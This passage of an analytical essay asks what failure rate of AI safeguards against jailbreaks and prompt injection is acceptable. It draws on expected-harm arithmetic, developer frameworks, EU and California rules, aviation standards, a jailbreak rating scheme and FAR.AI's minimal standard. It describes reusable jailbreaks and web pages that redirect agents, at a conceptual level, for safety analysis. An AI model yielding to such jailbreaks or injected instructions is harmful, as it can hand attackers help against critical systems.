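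The calculation also treats $p$ as fixed, which is more reasonable for the tutor than for the grid model. Suppose the grid developer meets her target, but each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone publishes a reusable jailbreak that works nine times in ten and goes unpatched for a week. About 190 of the year's attempts would fall in that week, and about 170 would succeed. This possibility alone adds about $170 million to her expected annual loss, 170 times her limit. For severe misuse, a low average failure rate therefore doesn't help much unless she also controls how likely anyone is to find a reusable jailbreak and how long it works.

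Expected harm can also be the wrong thing to limit. A yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost as a steady loss of $1 million a year, but a company that can plan for the steady loss might not survive losing $10 billion. A regulator might therefore cap the probability of a catastrophe separately. If the cap on a grid attack were 1 in a million per year, the acceptable failure rate would fall to 1 in 10 million.

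### What developers and rules require

Large developers write documents called frontier AI frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) explains that a company identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds and tests whether a model has reached them. If the model could then enable serious harm, the company adds safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They add that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, so it matters what each framework commits its company to do.

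OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This quantifies $h$, but the framework doesn't say how small the probability of such harm must be, or how often a safeguard may fail. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards met the standard, it said they must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model against well-protected critical systems, but it gave no acceptable failure rate.

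AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It still considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for hosted models, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This is a good reason to tolerate some failures when harm builds gradually. It is a weaker reason for a model like Astra, since the first misuse anyone notices could be a successful attack on critical infrastructure.

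OpenAI's standard can also change. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and say so publicly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but the company still applied the "sufficiently minimize" standard to Astra two weeks later.

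Anthropic rewrote its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and based it on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Its rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are more concrete about what the model may do. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
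- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, is also routine work for security professionals. Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, is mostly defensive. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a precaution.
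- **Benign use**, such as debugging, should pass, and any block is probably a mistake.

Anthropic is therefore strictest where a failure would help attackers most, as the calculation above implies it should be, but it does not say what share of prohibited requests may get through.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests and for safeguards that may underperform. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead, which can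 mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

In the grid example, the developer can accept a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If she thinks her tests might understate the rate tenfold, she could require a measured rate of 1 in a million. The code lets the company set both the tolerable risk and the margin, but the company must justify them. This margin is different from Anthropic's "safety margin", which concerns how many harmless requests a classifier blocks.

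METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might turn the code into company policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cautions that its example may not fully comply with the code.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which models face extra duties and doesn't limit how often they may fail. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define that phrase as a probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the same risk process to models covered by either law.

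In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as an attempt to show, by reasoning and evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Someone still has to decide what "acceptably" means. A safety case can make that decision easier to check because the developer has to write down assumptions about attackers and harm, as Clymer and colleagues did when they compared expected harm with a stated threshold.

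None of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, the EU code or California's law sets a maximum failure rate. This is partly reasonable, because a single percentage would mean little without a stated set of attacks and attacker budget. But it also makes a promise of sufficient protection hard to test. If two developers measured the same failure rate, one could call it sufficient and the other could refuse to release the model, without either breaking a rule.

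### Why aviation can state a number

Aviation regulators publish the failure rates they accept, with lower limits for more severe failures. European guidance for large aircraft allows a failure with major effects at most once in 100,000 flight hours on average, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

The guidance explains where the last figure comes from. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures together to cause one serious accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic and divided the allowance equally among them:

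$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

AI developers could borrow aviation's method by starting from a tolerable total failure rate, dividing it among the ways a model might cause serious harm, and setting stricter targets for worse outcomes. But they don't have the kind of accident records that aviation used to set its total, and they can't list all the failure modes they would need to divide it among.

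The more serious difference is that a jailbreak happens when someone looks for a weakness, and success encourages more attempts. Nobody chooses when a pump wears out, so engineers can estimate fairly well from past failures how often it will fail. The aviation guidance leaves out sabotage. Airports and airlines deal with attackers through passenger screening, locked cockpit doors and intelligence work, which is much closer to how a developer vets users and monitors accounts.

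Even for accidental failures, aviation regulators don't rely on the one-in-a-billion figure for software. They accept that engineers can't estimate the probability of software mistakes, so they require a stricter development process for software whose failure would do more harm. A language model is also software, and much harder to inspect than an aircraft's flight controls.

Timm and colleagues argue for backup safeguards by comparing them to a plane that can land after one engine fails. But engines usually fail independently, while an attacker who gets past one safeguard will keep adjusting the prompt until it gets past the next.

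### Grading jailbreaks by what they add

If no rule limits how many failures are acceptable, developers can at least agree on which ones matter most. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers cybersecurity, is an attempt to do this. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, with two for severity and two for likelihood.

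| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | The model is about as capable in an attack as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
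| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The framework combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the others. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use is unimportant on this scale if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. A zero means that developers should handle the problem through their usual policies and security procedures, and the Forum stresses that it does not make the jailbreak harmless.

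These scores correspond roughly to factors in the expected-harm calculation. Capability gain and scope affect how much harm a successful jailbreak can do, while ease of deployment and discovery affect how many people can attempt one. But the framework rates only jailbreaks that somebody has already found, so a developer can't use it to determine how many others exist or how often her safeguards will fail.

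Anthropic's earlier draft, from July 2026, has four very similar factors. It lets reviewers raise the calculated severity level, for example when a narrow jailbreak uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, but never lower it. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it just before then could have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

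The baseline in the Forum's framework also moves, which could weaken the incentive to improve. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that people can already buy on the black market or get from a less well-guarded model. If one developer leaves a capable model badly protected, a jailbreak of a better-protected rival gives attackers less that they couldn't already get, so it may receive a lower score. This is a sensible way to decide which problem to fix first, but it would be a poor way to decide what protection is acceptable, because each developer could point to the weakest model on the market.

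The Forum has not settled these rules. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, and it advises against relying on the ratings during the comment period.

### A floor that every developer could meet

FAR.AI defines what is clearly insufficient rather than what is sufficient. Timm and colleagues argue that a sufficient level of protection is much harder to define than a minimum, because attackers differ and look for the weakest point, and a full safety case needs detailed modelling of the risks. Under their Minimal Standard for Safeguards, developers should use defences that are already common in the industry against attacks that are already easy to obtain.

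No known or readily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The word "reliably" allows occasional failures. An attack that worked on half the requests in a domain would not have counted as universal in FAR.AI's tests, but half of a set of weapons questions is far too many for a developer to ignore.

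*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) calls the standard "deliberately modest". Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, as well as many subjects and kinds of failure, so passing it does not show that a model is secure. A failure is much more informative because it means the developer has left open a weakness that competitors already know how to close.

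*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. Both uses suit a minimum standard, but a pass should not be treated as permission to release a model regardless of how dangerous it is, because the standard depends on what other developers do and not on how much harm a failure would cause. If models became ten times more dangerous and their defences stayed the same, they would still pass the same tests.

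FAR.AI plans to update the standard as attacks and defences improve. This should raise the minimum level of protection over time, but only as fast as the better developers find defences that others can copy.

### Managing failures, preventing them or withholding the model

Many security specialists think failures can be managed but not eliminated. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that month, recommended designing systems to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. On this view, a company should assume that someone will eventually redirect its agent, and should limit what the agent can do when that happens.

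This fits the evidence on prompt injection well, and it directs attention to $q$ and $h$, which a developer can often reduce more dependably than $p$. An agent that can spend at most $50 without approval can't lose $5,000 in one unapproved purchase, however cleverly an attacker writes a web page. But "managing" a risk can become an excuse for tolerating whatever rate current defences achieve. To prevent this, the developer has to say in advance what level of risk would make her withdraw the system.

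Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, is more hopeful about a few dangerous subjects, even though his group's earlier research showed that adversarial play could beat superhuman Go programs and that several defences did not reliably stop it. In July 2026, he said in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* that some companies had defended against much of the problem, while others had not. FAR.AI went further and called security "a choice, not a limit of technology".

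Gleave does not claim that the problem is solved. A few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that safeguards "are not robust" and that researchers consistently find ways around them. He seems to be arguing that developers can make dangerous help much more expensive to get in a few subjects, and that some haven't done so. The hundredfold gap between models in FAR.AI's tests is good evidence for this. A skilled team can still succeed, though, as the AI Security Institute did when it broke GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest models in those tests, before its release.

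Others think some capabilities are too dangerous to accept any failure rate above zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares a superintelligent system that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine and argues that nobody should build superintelligence. David C made the narrower point that today's language models may not be a good fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

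A literal demand for zero failures is hard to defend when the possible harm is finite, because the formula then always allows some positive rate. People accept dams and chemical plants, which could also kill thousands. A more convincing argument is that the tolerable rate is too low for anyone to show that a model meets it. In the grid example, the developer would need about 300,000 independent attacks without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, and even that would cover only the kinds of attack she tried. If she can't find other evidence, she has a good reason not to offer the capability to the public.

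Withholding a capability does more harm when it has many legitimate users. In cybersecurity, defenders would lose a way to find flaws before criminals do, and attackers might turn to a less well-guarded model. Limited access, as with Astra and Mythos 5, preserves some of the benefit. Designing a biological weapon is a capability with few legitimate users, so withholding it does much less harm, and the case for offering it to anyone is weak.
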